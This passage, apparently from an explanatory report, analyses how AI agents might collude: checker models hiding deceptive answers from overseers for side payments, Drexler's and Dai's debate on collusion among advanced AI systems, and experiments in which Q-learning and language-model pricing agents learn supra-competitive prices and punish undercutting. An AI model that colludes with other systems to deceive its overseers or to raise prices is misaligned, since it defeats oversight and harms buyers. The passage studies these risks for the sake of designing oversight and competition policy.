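Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm and the agency can sign a side contract and that both will honour it. Two AI agents usually have no such contract. If the worker promises to reward the checker after it has kept quiet, the worker can benefit from the silence and then refuse.

Repeated dealing can replace the contract. Suppose the worker gains S in each round that the checker stays silent, and pays x afterwards. If it keeps paying, its total is (S − x)/(1 − d), where d is its patience. If it refuses once and the checker never helps it again, it gets only S. Paying is at least as good when x is no more than dS. The checker receives x/(1 + L), so the bonus that prevents the deal falls to

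d × S / (1 + L).

With S at 160, L at 1 and d at 0.75, a bonus of 60 is enough, compared with 80 when agents can make binding promises. An overseer who gives a worker a different checker each time can offer an even smaller bonus, because the worker has less future cooperation to lose. If agents had a reliable way to make their promises binding, this saving would disappear.

### Can designers prevent collusion among advanced AI systems?

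The economic models take the supervisor and the worker as given. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler instead starts from the fact that designers choose which AI systems to build and how to connect them. He considers systems that answer questions far better than human experts. Designers might not trust any one of these systems, so they would use others to criticise its answers. Drexler argues that designers can readily prevent the systems from colluding to deceive people, provided the systems differ enough and have separate tasks.

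The conditions that Drexler lists affect both causes:

| Condition that hinders collusion | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Many systems would have to take part | Coordination costs |
| The systems have different histories | Coordination costs |
| Messages can pass only through limited channels | Coordination costs |
| The systems see little of one another's actions | Coordination costs |
| They lack shared knowledge of their situation | Coordination costs |
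| One defector is enough to ruin the plan | Incentives, because partial collusion earns nothing |
| The systems have opposed objectives | Incentives |
| Each decision stands alone | Incentives, because there is no later round to protect |

Most of these conditions raise coordination costs. Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* focuses on incentives, and on what would make collusion "a losing strategy" even for a thoroughly self-interested system. The difference matters because barriers to coordination may weaken as AI systems get better at predicting one another, but that skill gives a system no reason to collude if it gains nothing by doing so.

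Critics reply that systems far more capable than people would notice that they could all do better by cooperating, and would find a way to do so that the designers had missed. They argue that systems with different goals would still have a motive to cooperate, because their goals are rarely exact opposites. Coordination costs would be low, on this view, because the systems could predict one another well enough to cooperate without messages. Drexler answers that the critics need to show that every possible arrangement would fail, whereas the case for using many systems requires only some that work. This logic is fair, but it supports a weaker conclusion than "readily", because designers also need to recognise a working arrangement before they depend on it.

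The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that anyone who can't achieve a goal safely with one AI shouldn't expect to do so with two or more. In *On heterogeneous objectives*, Christiano (2015) quotes this advice and calls it an important mistake. He also thinks that worries about collusion have led people to dismiss otherwise promising ways of controlling AI.

Giving agents opposed objectives doesn't reliably prevent them from colluding against their overseer. Laffont and Tirole extended their model to include local residents who suffer from the firm's pollution. When the firm's costs are low, the firm wants Congress not to know, because it then keeps its extra profit. When costs are high, the residents want Congress not to know, because an uninformed Congress orders less output, which causes less pollution. Each may therefore pay for the agency's silence, and giving the residents more power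 raises the firm's profit, though this may reverse if Congress can shut the firm down. Consumers want more output, so they gain from the truth and never pay for silence. A critic added to a group of AI systems should likewise gain when the overseer learns the truth, because having a different goal from the other systems isn't enough.

Using more AI critics helps only if they decide independently. If each of ten critics independently has a 90 per cent chance of letting a deceptive answer pass, all ten will do so about 35 per cent of the time. Ten copies of one model that receive the same input may all make the same choice, in which case all ten will let the answer pass close to 90 per cent of the time. Drexler accepts that designers must sometimes count copies as a single source of information, but argues that restricted communication channels and separate roles can still limit what copies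 do together.

### Do shared goals make coordination cheap?

Wei Dai, who writes about the strategic consequences of advanced AI, has long argued that AI systems will cooperate more easily than people do. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with each other's secrecy. Companies that merge avoid some of this, but have to control their own staff. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because they could build a new AI to act for both. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai describes AIs merging by combining their utility functions, the rules by which they rank outcomes.

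Merging involves both coordination costs and incentives. Agreeing on the new AI and checking that it matches the agreement are coordination costs. Once it is running, it pursues the combined goal and neither side can cheat, which changes the incentives. If merging were easy, lower coordination costs would therefore strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) makes a later argument that doesn't rely on explicit utility functions. Dai imagines a company staffed entirely by artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems able to do the full range of human intellectual work. All of them are loyal to the chief executive. Human companies stop growing partly because the cost of coordinating staff rises faster than the number of staff. Dai expects the AGI company to avoid almost all of this cost, specifically the part "caused by value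 differences", which includes monitoring staff and paying them to be honest.

Much of that is about motive, in the terms used here. Workers with the same goal don't need watching because they have no reason to cheat. It is also about loyal workers, whose shared goal is the one their overseer wants, so their cooperation isn't collusion. Sharing a goal would help them collude only if that goal differed from the overseer's. A passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in the discussion of Dai's post, shows the danger. An AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees whom outsiders could bribe to inform on it.

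Tirole's model shows why it would be difficult to bribe them into reporting honestly. Suppose the checker gives the worker's gain, S, a weight w relative to its own, so that silence is worth wS to it even if the worker pays it nothing. The bonus for an honest report then has to be at least the larger of wS and S/(1 + L). If S is 100 and L is 1, a selfish checker needs a bonus of 50. A checker that cares about the worker's gain as much as its own needs 100, whatever the value of L, because the worker doesn't have to pay it to stay silent. If the two share a goal that the overseer's rewards don't serve at all, no bonus will work.

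The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in the same discussion that agents with the same values still have different information, and that sharing it can take a lot of effort. In Shah's experience, people in large companies struggled more with a plan too big to grasp than with conflicting aims. Dai proposed calling such obstacles "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences", which is close to what coordination costs mean here. Dai thought they mattered less than conflicting aims, and Shah came to agree.

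The economist Robin Hanson made the related objection that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Dai couldn't find where Hanson had explained what else gets in the way. Schelling's lost travellers faced one such obstacle, because they shared a goal but still had to guess the same meeting place. Copies of one model may find this easy if they tend to make the same guess, but that claim needs its own evidence.

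Dai and Drexler are closer than they first appear. Shah pointed out that Drexler's specialised systems, each built for its own task, would have conflicting aims and so wouldn't coordinate as easily as Dai describes. Dai agreed, but thought competition would therefore push developers away from such systems and towards a single AGI. Competition might also work against systems that people can shut down, which, as *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out, could not easily merge with systems that refuse to be shut down. Drexler expects developers to want diverse systems anyway, since competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers. Dai and Drexler therefore disagree partly about whether the differences that stop AI systems from colluding would also slow their honest work enough for developers to abandon diverse systems.

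## Do pricing algorithms collude when they cannot communicate?

Rival sellers both earn more if their prices stay high, but the programs that set those prices usually cannot send each other messages. If collusion required messages, the programs would compete. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this by letting simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Nobody told the algorithms to collude, and they started with no knowledge of the market or each other, but they still learned to keep prices well above the competitive level.

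### How a Q-learning seller sets its price

Each seller in the experiment is a Q-learning algorithm. It keeps a table with one entry for every price it can charge in every situation it can face. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the total profit from charging price p in situation s and then choosing the highest-rated price in every later round, with later profits discounted. After each round, the algorithm updates only the entry for the price it has just charged:

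new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + d × highest entry in the next situation].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and d is the discount factor. The algorithm also has to experiment, because it can improve its entry for a price only by charging that price. In round t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise it charges the price with the highest entry. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and β was 0.000004, so the algorithm was choosing at random 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 rounds and 2 per cent after a million.

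The market has two sellers with similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. If a seller charges p and its rival charges p′, the share of potential customers who buy from it is

e^((2 − p)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − p′)/0.25) + 1].

The 1 at the end represents the option of buying from neither seller. The competitive price is about 1.47, which earns each seller 0.223 a round, and the price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.92, which earns each 0.337. A seller that undercuts a rival charging 1.92 can earn 0.412. With these profits and perfect monitoring, the lasting condition from the earlier model requires a patience of about 0.4. The algorithms' discount factor was 0.95, well above that level, so they could sustain collusion if they found it.

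Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices and could see what both sellers had charged in the previous round. That makes 225 possible situations and 3,375 entries in each table.

Such a table can record a threat of punishment as a low entry for cutting the price, without the algorithm planning anything. Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 in the last round. If they keep doing so, each earns 0.323 a round, which is worth 6.46 in total. Suppose the entry for cutting to 1.62 happens to be 6.50, so the algorithm cuts. It earns 0.355 in that round, but the rival then lowers its own price, and the highest entry in the new situation is only 6.20. The bracket in the update rule is now 0.355 + 0.95 × 6.20, or 6.245, which lowers the entry for cutting to about 6.46, the same as the value of staying at 1.78. A second experience of the same kind lowers it to 6.43, and the algorithm stops cutting.

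### What the algorithms learned

Calvano and colleagues ran each of 1,000 pairs of algorithms until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. They then divided each seller's profit above the competitive level by the most it could have gained from full collusion. The average was 85 per cent, and it stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of α and β.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the algorithms were punishing each other, since high profits alone would not show this. After each pair had settled, they forced one algorithm to undercut for a single round, then let both return to their learned strategies. Where both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the undercutting algorithm's discounted profit by 3 to 4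 per cent on average, and more than 95 per cent of such cuts reduced its profit.

When the forced price cut was small, both algorithms dropped their prices below it before returning to the old price. This is the clearest sign of punishment, which has to be large enough to make even a small cut unprofitable. Algorithms that were merely drifting back to the old price would not first move further away from it.

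None of the pairs learned the grim trigger strategy of the earlier model, in which one act of cheating ends cooperation forever. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms' constant experimenting. Sooner or later one algorithm would have tried a low price at random, which under grim trigger would have started a permanent price war.

Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it. The share of the possible gain fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. In early laboratory markets, by contrast, four people who could not talk almost never colluded, although some later experiments found more collusion. Unequal costs, which give sellers something to disagree about, also had less effect than one might expect. When one seller's unit cost was only a quarter of the other's, the pair still achieved 71 per cent of the possible gain. The algorithms could not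 share the gains through side payments, and they settled on prices that favoured the less efficient seller and lowered their joint profit.

Random entry and exit by another seller weakened collusion the most. The share fell below 60 per cent, punishments became mild, and a sizeable fraction of price cuts were profitable.

### Was coordination free?

The algorithms sent no messages, but they took a very long time to settle. With α and β in the middle of the tested range, learning took 850,000 rounds on average. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, that would be about eight years, and they would charge random prices for much of that time. Learning took the place of the agreement in the earlier model, and its cost corresponds to k. Each pair also arrived at its own arrangement, so an algorithm paired with a new rival had to relearn much of it.

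*Artificial Collusion*, a detailed analysis of how Q-learning produces high prices, concludes that the method takes too long to reach collusive equilibria to matter for a firm's objective. It also objects that the simulation commits all sellers to the same algorithm and starts them at the same time. Calvano and colleagues reply to the first point in part by showing that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete. They also suggest that firms could train their algorithms in simulations before using them, and that faster methods exist. The simulation therefore shows that algorithms can learn to collude without communicating, but gives little idea of how often they would do so in a real market. Language-model sellers may reach collusive prices sooner, since they have already been trained on information about pricing.

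### What happens without patience or memory?

If the lasting condition holds, collusion should disappear when sellers stop caring about the future or can't tell whether a rival has cheated. Calvano and colleagues tested both predictions. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, just under the 0.4 that full collusion requires, the algorithms' share of the possible gain fell from 85 to 16 per cent. Even the 16 per cent overstates the remaining collusion, because the algorithms could not choose exactly the competitive price, and rounding up to the next available price would already yield about 12 per cent.

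The gain declined gradually, starting well before the discount factor fell to 0.4, much as people in the laboratory cooperated less when cooperation was barely sustainable. Below 0.35 the gain rose slightly again. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because the discount factor also changes how quickly new information replaces old in the algorithm's table, so the experiment did not vary only the incentive to cooperate.

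Removing the algorithms' memory had a similar effect. An algorithm that can't see last round's prices can't respond to them, so r in the earlier model drops to zero. The remaining gain was only slightly larger than rounding prices would produce.

These algorithms therefore colluded only when they were patient, which gave them an incentive to cooperate, and could see a rival's prices, which made it easier to coordinate. Removing either condition brought prices close to the competitive level.

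### Sellers who move in turn

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same instant. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) therefore had two Q-learning algorithms take turns setting prices. They sold identical products, so the cheaper seller served the whole market. Each algorithm based its price only on its rival's current price. That price stayed fixed until the rival's next turn, so an algorithm could respond to a price cut without a record of earlier prices.

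After 500,000 rounds of learning with seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 pairs of sellers settled on a price above the competitive level, and neither seller could gain by changing its strategy. Of these pairs, 241 reached the price that maximises joint profit. When Klein forced a seller from these 241 pairs to undercut its rival, prices kept falling for a few rounds and then jumped back, and the seller that undercut lost more than it had gained.

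With 25 possible prices, the sellers instead undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped back to a high price, and then the cycle began again. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, so buyers still paid too much, but the sellers were not holding each other to a shared price. Almost none of these outcomes was an equilibrium. The same seller lost profit by raising the price every time, while the other benefited, and the seller that raised it could have earned more with a different strategy.

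### Evidence from German petrol stations

Researchers can't easily tell whether any of this happens outside simulations, because firms seldom reveal which pricing software they use. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used German petrol stations' prices to infer which stations had adopted pricing software, which became widely available there in 2017. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public database, which gives researchers their data and lets each station track its rivals' prices almost perfectly.

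Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, summarise it in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. To identify adopters, the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures had their sharpest changes within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

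Comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading if, for example, better-managed stations were both more profitable and quicker to buy software. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidise software for all its stations, and that decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one of them.

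By this method, adopting a pricing algorithm raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15 per cent. Assad and colleagues found an increase only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted one, and Clark and Ershov estimated that rise at almost 40 per cent.

This contrast is the most informative part of the study. If the software only predicted demand better, it should also have helped a station with no competitors, or the only adopter in a market of three. A gain that occurs only when every station adopts must come from how the programs interact.

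Price rises that occur only when the programs compete with each other do not show that the programs punish each other, because programs that learn badly in the same way could produce the same pattern. The evidence for punishment is more indirect. Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues also reported that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted the algorithms. That delay is consistent with algorithms learning to collude, but also with other kinds of slow learning.

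It is also unclear whether these stations had a way to communicate. Harrington (2024) reports that many stations across Germany adopted software from a single supplier, a2i Systems. If local rivals use the same program, its supplier could pass information between them or design the program to raise their joint profit. Assad and colleagues couldn't observe which program each station used, and they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any supplier or brand.

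### High prices from incomplete learning

Prices can also stay high because a seller has never learned that undercutting pays. In the earlier model, two sellers earn 12 each if both charge a high price and 6 each if both charge a low one. A seller that undercuts alone earns 14 and leaves its rival with 2. Suppose the sellers ignore future profits and cannot base their prices on past prices, and that by chance they have always tried the same price at the same time. Each then estimates that the high price earns 12 and the low price earns 6, so both charge the high price. They do so without any threat of retaliation, even though either could earn 14 by undercutting in the next round.

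One lucky experiment isn't enough to correct this. If a seller undercuts alone and its learning rate is 0.1, its entry for the low price rises from 6 to 6.8, still far below the 12 for the high price. Even if its rival kept charging the high price, the seller would need 14 such experiments before the low price had the higher entry. An algorithm that stops experimenting before then keeps charging the high price.

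Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, traced high prices to the fact that a Q-learning algorithm learns only about the price it charged. They compared Q-learning with algorithms that also calculate what every other price would have earned in each round. In the example, such an algorithm would record 14 for the low price after a single round and undercut in the next. Among algorithms that gave no weight to future profits, those that made this calculation ended at competitive prices, while those that didn't could end close to the monopoly price.

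Abada and Lambin (2023) found a similar problem among algorithms that bought and sold stored electricity. The algorithms' decisions looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin argued that the cause could be too little exploration rather than a sophisticated strategy.

Experiments can also become correlated without a coincidence at the start. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied a method that tries whichever price still has the highest potential profit. If demand contains no random noise, two sellers using this method soon hold the same information and choose the same prices. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) recount in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that the two are fully synchronised from the third round on. The sellers therefore never see what happens when one undercuts the other.

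Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) showed that the link can also arise between algorithms that experiment at random. When both sellers charge the low price, each updates its entry for that price in nearly every round, and the entry falls quickly. The entry for the high price hardly changes because the sellers rarely try it. Once the low-price entry drops below the high-price entry, both sellers switch back to the high price at about the same time. This effect requires slow learning, and Baek and colleagues note that it can disappear with other learning rates.

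### Sellers who leave their rivals out

Many firms use a simpler method than Q-learning. They fit a line to their own past prices and sales, and charge the price that the line predicts will earn the most. Baek and colleagues show that this method can raise prices if the line leaves out what rivals charge.

The earlier market, in which a seller charging p sells 10 − 2p + p′ units at a cost of 1 each, shows how. Raising the price by 1 really costs the seller 2 units of sales. But suppose the rival's price has tended to rise by κ whenever its own price rose by 1. The rival's rises sent some customers back, so the seller's records show a loss of only 2 − κ units. Customers look less sensitive to price than they are. If both sellers make this mistake and charge the price that then looks best, prices settle at

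p = (12 − κ) / (3 − κ).

This gives the competitive price of 4 when κ is 0, a price of 4.6 when κ is 0.5, and a price of 5.5 when κ is 1, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. Neither seller looks at the other's price or has a reason to punish the other.

In Baek and colleagues' model, sellers first choose random prices independently, then start following their fitted lines. If their average starting prices were similar and on the same side of the competitive price, their prices all move in the same direction and so become correlated. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of starting averages lead to prices above the competitive level. If all sellers start from the same average and vary their prices very little, they reach the monopoly price in the long run when that average is below the competitive price or above the monopoly price. If it is anywhere in between,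 their prices stay where they began. Simulations based on Greater Boston's rental market, with more realistic demand and a limited number of rounds, also produced high prices.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, are more doubtful that such prices would last. In their model, sellers keep adding random changes to their prices. If the changes never fade, they break the correlation, κ goes to 0 and prices become competitive. If the changes fade, even slowly, where prices settle depends on chance. In three runs of the same simulation with slowly fading changes, prices ended near the competitive price in one, near the collusive price in another and in between in the third.

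Wu and Zeevi also let sellers choose whether to include rivals' prices in their estimates. A seller that includes them always earns more than one that doesn't, so every seller has a reason to switch, and prices become competitive once they do. The disagreement with Baek and colleagues is therefore about whether firms keep using the simple method. They might, since Wu and Zeevi concede that collecting rivals' prices can be costly or impossible. But the resulting prices would be much more fragile than prices protected by a threat, because they would last only while every seller overlooked a better option.

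### Telling a threat from a mistake

Several tests can separate learned punishment from these artefacts of learning:

| Test | A threat keeps prices high | Incomplete or mistaken learning keeps prices high |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to undercut | The rival retaliates and the cut loses money | The cut makes money |
| Remove patience or memory | Prices fall to near the competitive level | Prices can stay high |
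| Calculate a seller's best reply to its rival's strategy | The seller is already close to it | Another strategy would earn clearly more |
| Let sellers learn what other prices would earn | High prices can survive | Prices fall |

The algorithms in the 2020 experiment pass the first two tests, as the forced cuts and the loss of patience or memory showed. They also do well on the third: in about half the pairs, both algorithms played an exact best reply to each other, and on average an algorithm lost only 0.2 per cent of its profit by not playing its best reply. The experiment did not include the fourth test directly, but the algorithms tended to capture the largest share of the possible gain when they explored extensively. Too little exploration would produce the opposite pattern.

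An older experiment fails the second test. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) had Q-learning firms choose how much to produce, and found that they restricted output, which raises prices. But firms without patience or memory restricted output even more. As Calvano and colleagues point out, those firms could not collude, so they had probably failed to learn their best strategy.

In a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue that their disagreement with Asker, Fershtman and Pakes comes from how algorithms explore. Some algorithms try prices at random, while others work through the possible prices mechanically. They maintain that the random ones learn genuine collusion even if they learn only from the prices they charge. This defends the 2020 result but doesn't extend it to other designs. Two programs can charge the same high price for different reasons, so finding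 out whether a particular program is colluding requires testing it.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities demand a firm's pricing algorithm and run it in a simulated copy of the market, which they could never do with a human manager. They could then force a price cut and see whether the algorithm retaliates. Outside a simulation, investigators can only wait for price cuts to happen, as the petrol study did, and those cuts may have causes that also affect the rival.

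Whether high prices come from collusion or from mistaken estimates matters because the same remedy can have opposite effects. Klein observes that forbidding algorithms to use rivals' prices would prevent collusion in the turn-taking market, since a seller can't punish a price cut it can't see. But the ban would also make every seller leave its rivals out of its estimates, which could raise prices where nobody was colluding. For sellers that make this mistake, better information about rivals lowers prices. Closing a message channel would do nothing in either market, because the Q-learning sellers collude without one and the mistaken sellers aren't colluding. The mistaken sellers' high prices come from estimation errors rather than from easier coordination or a stronger incentive to cooperate, and would fall if the sellers learned to compete properly.

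## How do patience and information affect language-model pricing agents?

A language-model agent doesn't need the long training that Q-learning does, and its owner states the goal in ordinary words. An experimenter can therefore vary the agent's patience by rewriting its instructions, and limit its information by leaving prices out of the data it receives.

### High prices from ordinary instructions

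*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The competitive price is about 1.47, and a price of about 1.92 maximises the sellers' joint profit. Each run lasted 300 rounds. An agent could see both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer program, and it could not send messages. GPT-4 could handle the pricing task, since it found the most profitable price in all three test runs without a rival.

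The instructions told every agent to put long-run profit first. The first version added that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. In 21 runs with each version, prices typically ended above the competitive level. They averaged 1.69 with the second version. With the first version, they were higher, sometimes above 1.92, and the sellers' combined profit came close to the maximum.

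The remark about selling more gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first version whether a lower price usually sells more, they said yes all 20 times. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on. It did not change the profit from any pair of prices or what the agents could see. Under the sorting rule, it therefore counts as an incentive only if it changed how much weight the agents gave to future profit, which an experimenter can't observe directly.

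In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Prices averaged 1.79, and the sellers captured about 43 per cent of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought.

### Fear of price wars

The agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound each run to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9 per cent of the gap between the competitive price and the joint-profit price. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by 0.038. Both replacements also erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure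 can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

The retaliation the agents wanted to avoid was quite mild. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent with the first version of the instructions charged only about 0.01 less in the next round. Agents also tended to stay near their own last price, so the response to a permanent cut of 0.10 would build up over time, but only to about 0.02. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.60. With a response that small, its profit would rise from 0.327 to about 0.347 a round. Fish and colleagues estimated the response from ordinary price movements, and a large forced cut might provoke a stronger one. Still, these agents may have kept prices high because they expected a price war that their rivals would not have started.

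### Writing patience into the prompt

Fish and colleagues also told some agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Prices hardly changed, averaging 1.685 with this instruction and 1.689 without it. But the researchers didn't tell the agents how strongly to prefer earlier profit. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, and full collusion in this market requires a discount factor of only about 0.4.

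Keppo and colleagues set the discount factor in each agent's prompt at 0.95 for patient sellers and at 0 for myopic sellers, for whom only the current round counts. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a freely available model, and sold in the same market. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early once the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds.

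| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | What differs from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both see past prices | 1.80 | 22% | |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 0% | Incentives |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | Incentives |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | Coordination costs |
| One is a smaller language model | 1.78 | 21% | Mainly coordination costs |
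| One is a Q-learning algorithm that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | Mainly coordination costs |
| One is a Q-learning algorithm that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% | Mainly coordination costs |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence about incentives. Both pairs used the same language model and saw the same data, but only the patient pair kept prices high. The myopic pair's prices settled almost exactly at the level expected of sellers that care only about the current round, which suggests that the number in the prompt worked as intended.

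The mixed pair, with one patient seller and one myopic seller, is harder to explain. Collusion requires both sellers to meet the lasting condition, and a myopic seller never can, so it should fail completely. Yet prices stayed 10 per cent above the competitive level.

Most of that rise could come from price leadership, which raises prices without threats or an enforced agreement. If the myopic seller always charges whatever would earn it the most against its rival's last price, the patient seller does best to hold its own price at about 1.64, because the myopic seller will respond with about 1.55. Both then earn more than they would at the competitive price of 1.47, and the average price is about 8 per cent higher. In a run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60.

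### Taking away the rival's prices

In another condition, both sellers were patient, but one could see only its own prices, sales and profit. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, this seller held its price at 1.60. The informed seller tried 1.65 and got no response. Since its rival didn't react to price cuts either, it could undercut freely and settled at 1.55, close to the 1.53 that would earn it the most against a rival fixed at 1.60.

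Hiding prices made cheating harder to detect but not impossible. Demand in this market has no random element, so if a seller keeps its price and its sales fall, its rival must have cut its price. Stigler expected cartel members to make this inference, but the uninformed seller did not use the evidence it had.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that hiding rival prices from a pair of identical selling agents roughly halved the rise in prices. Giving the agents a summary of past rounds instead of the full record had a similar effect. However, each condition had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

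The agents' notes suggest that, besides hiding cheating, the missing data made agents think less about their rival. When agents could see rival prices and the full record, 96 to 99 per cent of the notes discussed the rival. When they had only summaries without rival prices, 3 to 6 per cent did. An agent that doesn't think about its rival's response has no reason to pass up a profitable price cut. Hiding prices counts as a higher coordination cost, but it may also change how a language-model agent thinks about the future, and that effect is harder to classify.

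Hiding a rival's price from an agent doesn't always restore competition. Bichler and colleagues also paired agents with different set-ups in a market where the cheaper seller serves every customer. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price learned from its own sales that customers still bought at high prices. It priced just below its rival most of the time and earned 71 per cent of the profit. The market price was 0.26, lower than the 0.36 in a run where both agents could see prices, but still far above the competitive range, whose upper end was about 0.13.

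### Why 10 per cent and 7 per cent don't rank the causes

Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell further when one seller lost its data than when one seller became myopic. Making both sellers myopic eliminated the whole price rise, but they did not test the case where both lacked data, so these results do not show that information matters more than patience.

The two changes also have no common scale. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0 removes all patience, while the seller without price data still had some information because it could see its own sales. A smaller cut, to 0.5, would still leave sellers above the 0.4 that collusion requires when monitoring is perfect. In the model, monitoring could fall even further. With a discount factor of 0.95, full collusion could last even if a partner noticed cheating only about 3 per cent of the time. A fairer comparison would reduce patience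 and monitoring in steps, for both sellers, and record where collusion breaks down.

Which of the two conditions leads to higher prices depends on the language model. Keppo and colleagues ran a smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Prices rose 36 per cent above the competitive level when one seller was myopic and 42 per cent when one seller lacked data.

The GPT-5-mini results also show why a price rise can be a poor measure of collusion. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, well above the price that maximises their joint profit. At 2.31 each earns about 0.24 a round, barely more than the competitive 0.22. The pair with one myopic seller colluded more successfully, judged by profit. Their price averaged 2.00, at which each would earn about 0.33, close to the maximum of 0.34. Two myopic sellers charged 1.05, just above cost, and earned about a tenth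 of the competitive profit. No seller trying to maximise its current profit would charge so little. The discount factor clearly influenced these agents, but they can't have been calculating the most profitable price for a given discount factor.

### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with more than two patient sellers. They reported prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. All three figures use a competitive price of 1.47, which is correct only for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join the market, while the joint-profit price rises. Recalculating both prices from the demand formula changes the results.

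| Sellers | Competitive price | Joint-profit price | Price reached | Above competitive price | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 26% |

Three sellers reached the joint-profit price exactly. Adding more sellers weakened collusion, but buyers facing five sellers still paid about 15 per cent too much. That figure is probably too low, because the five sellers' prices never settled and Keppo and colleagues recorded the lowest price in the final round.

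Adding sellers changes payoffs as well as coordination costs, since a seller that undercuts four rivals gains more customers than one that undercuts a single rival. The patience needed for full collusion rises from about 0.4 with two sellers to about 0.62 with five. These sellers' patience was 0.95, well above both thresholds, so they had enough incentive to keep to an agreement and more likely struggled to reach one. Two sellers took 195 rounds on average to settle, three took 208 and four took 542.

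### When the sellers run different software

Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one barely changed the final price, but the sellers took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. In the terms of the earlier model, the mismatch raised coordination costs without making the agreement less stable.

Prices did not settle when a language model was paired with a Q-learning algorithm. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the two could not interpret each other's signals. The payoffs and the discount factor were the same as before, so the instability points to coordination costs. But Q-learning algorithms needed 850,000 rounds on average to learn in the earlier experiments, and here they had only 1,000 to adjust to an unfamiliar partner. The instability didn't help buyers much. When the algorithm was still learning, the final price was slightly higher than in the pair where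 one seller lacked data.

Lee (2026) tested mixtures of models more systematically in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Each market had four sellers running the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and every seller received the same instruction to maximise long-run profit.

| Models in the market | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
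|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
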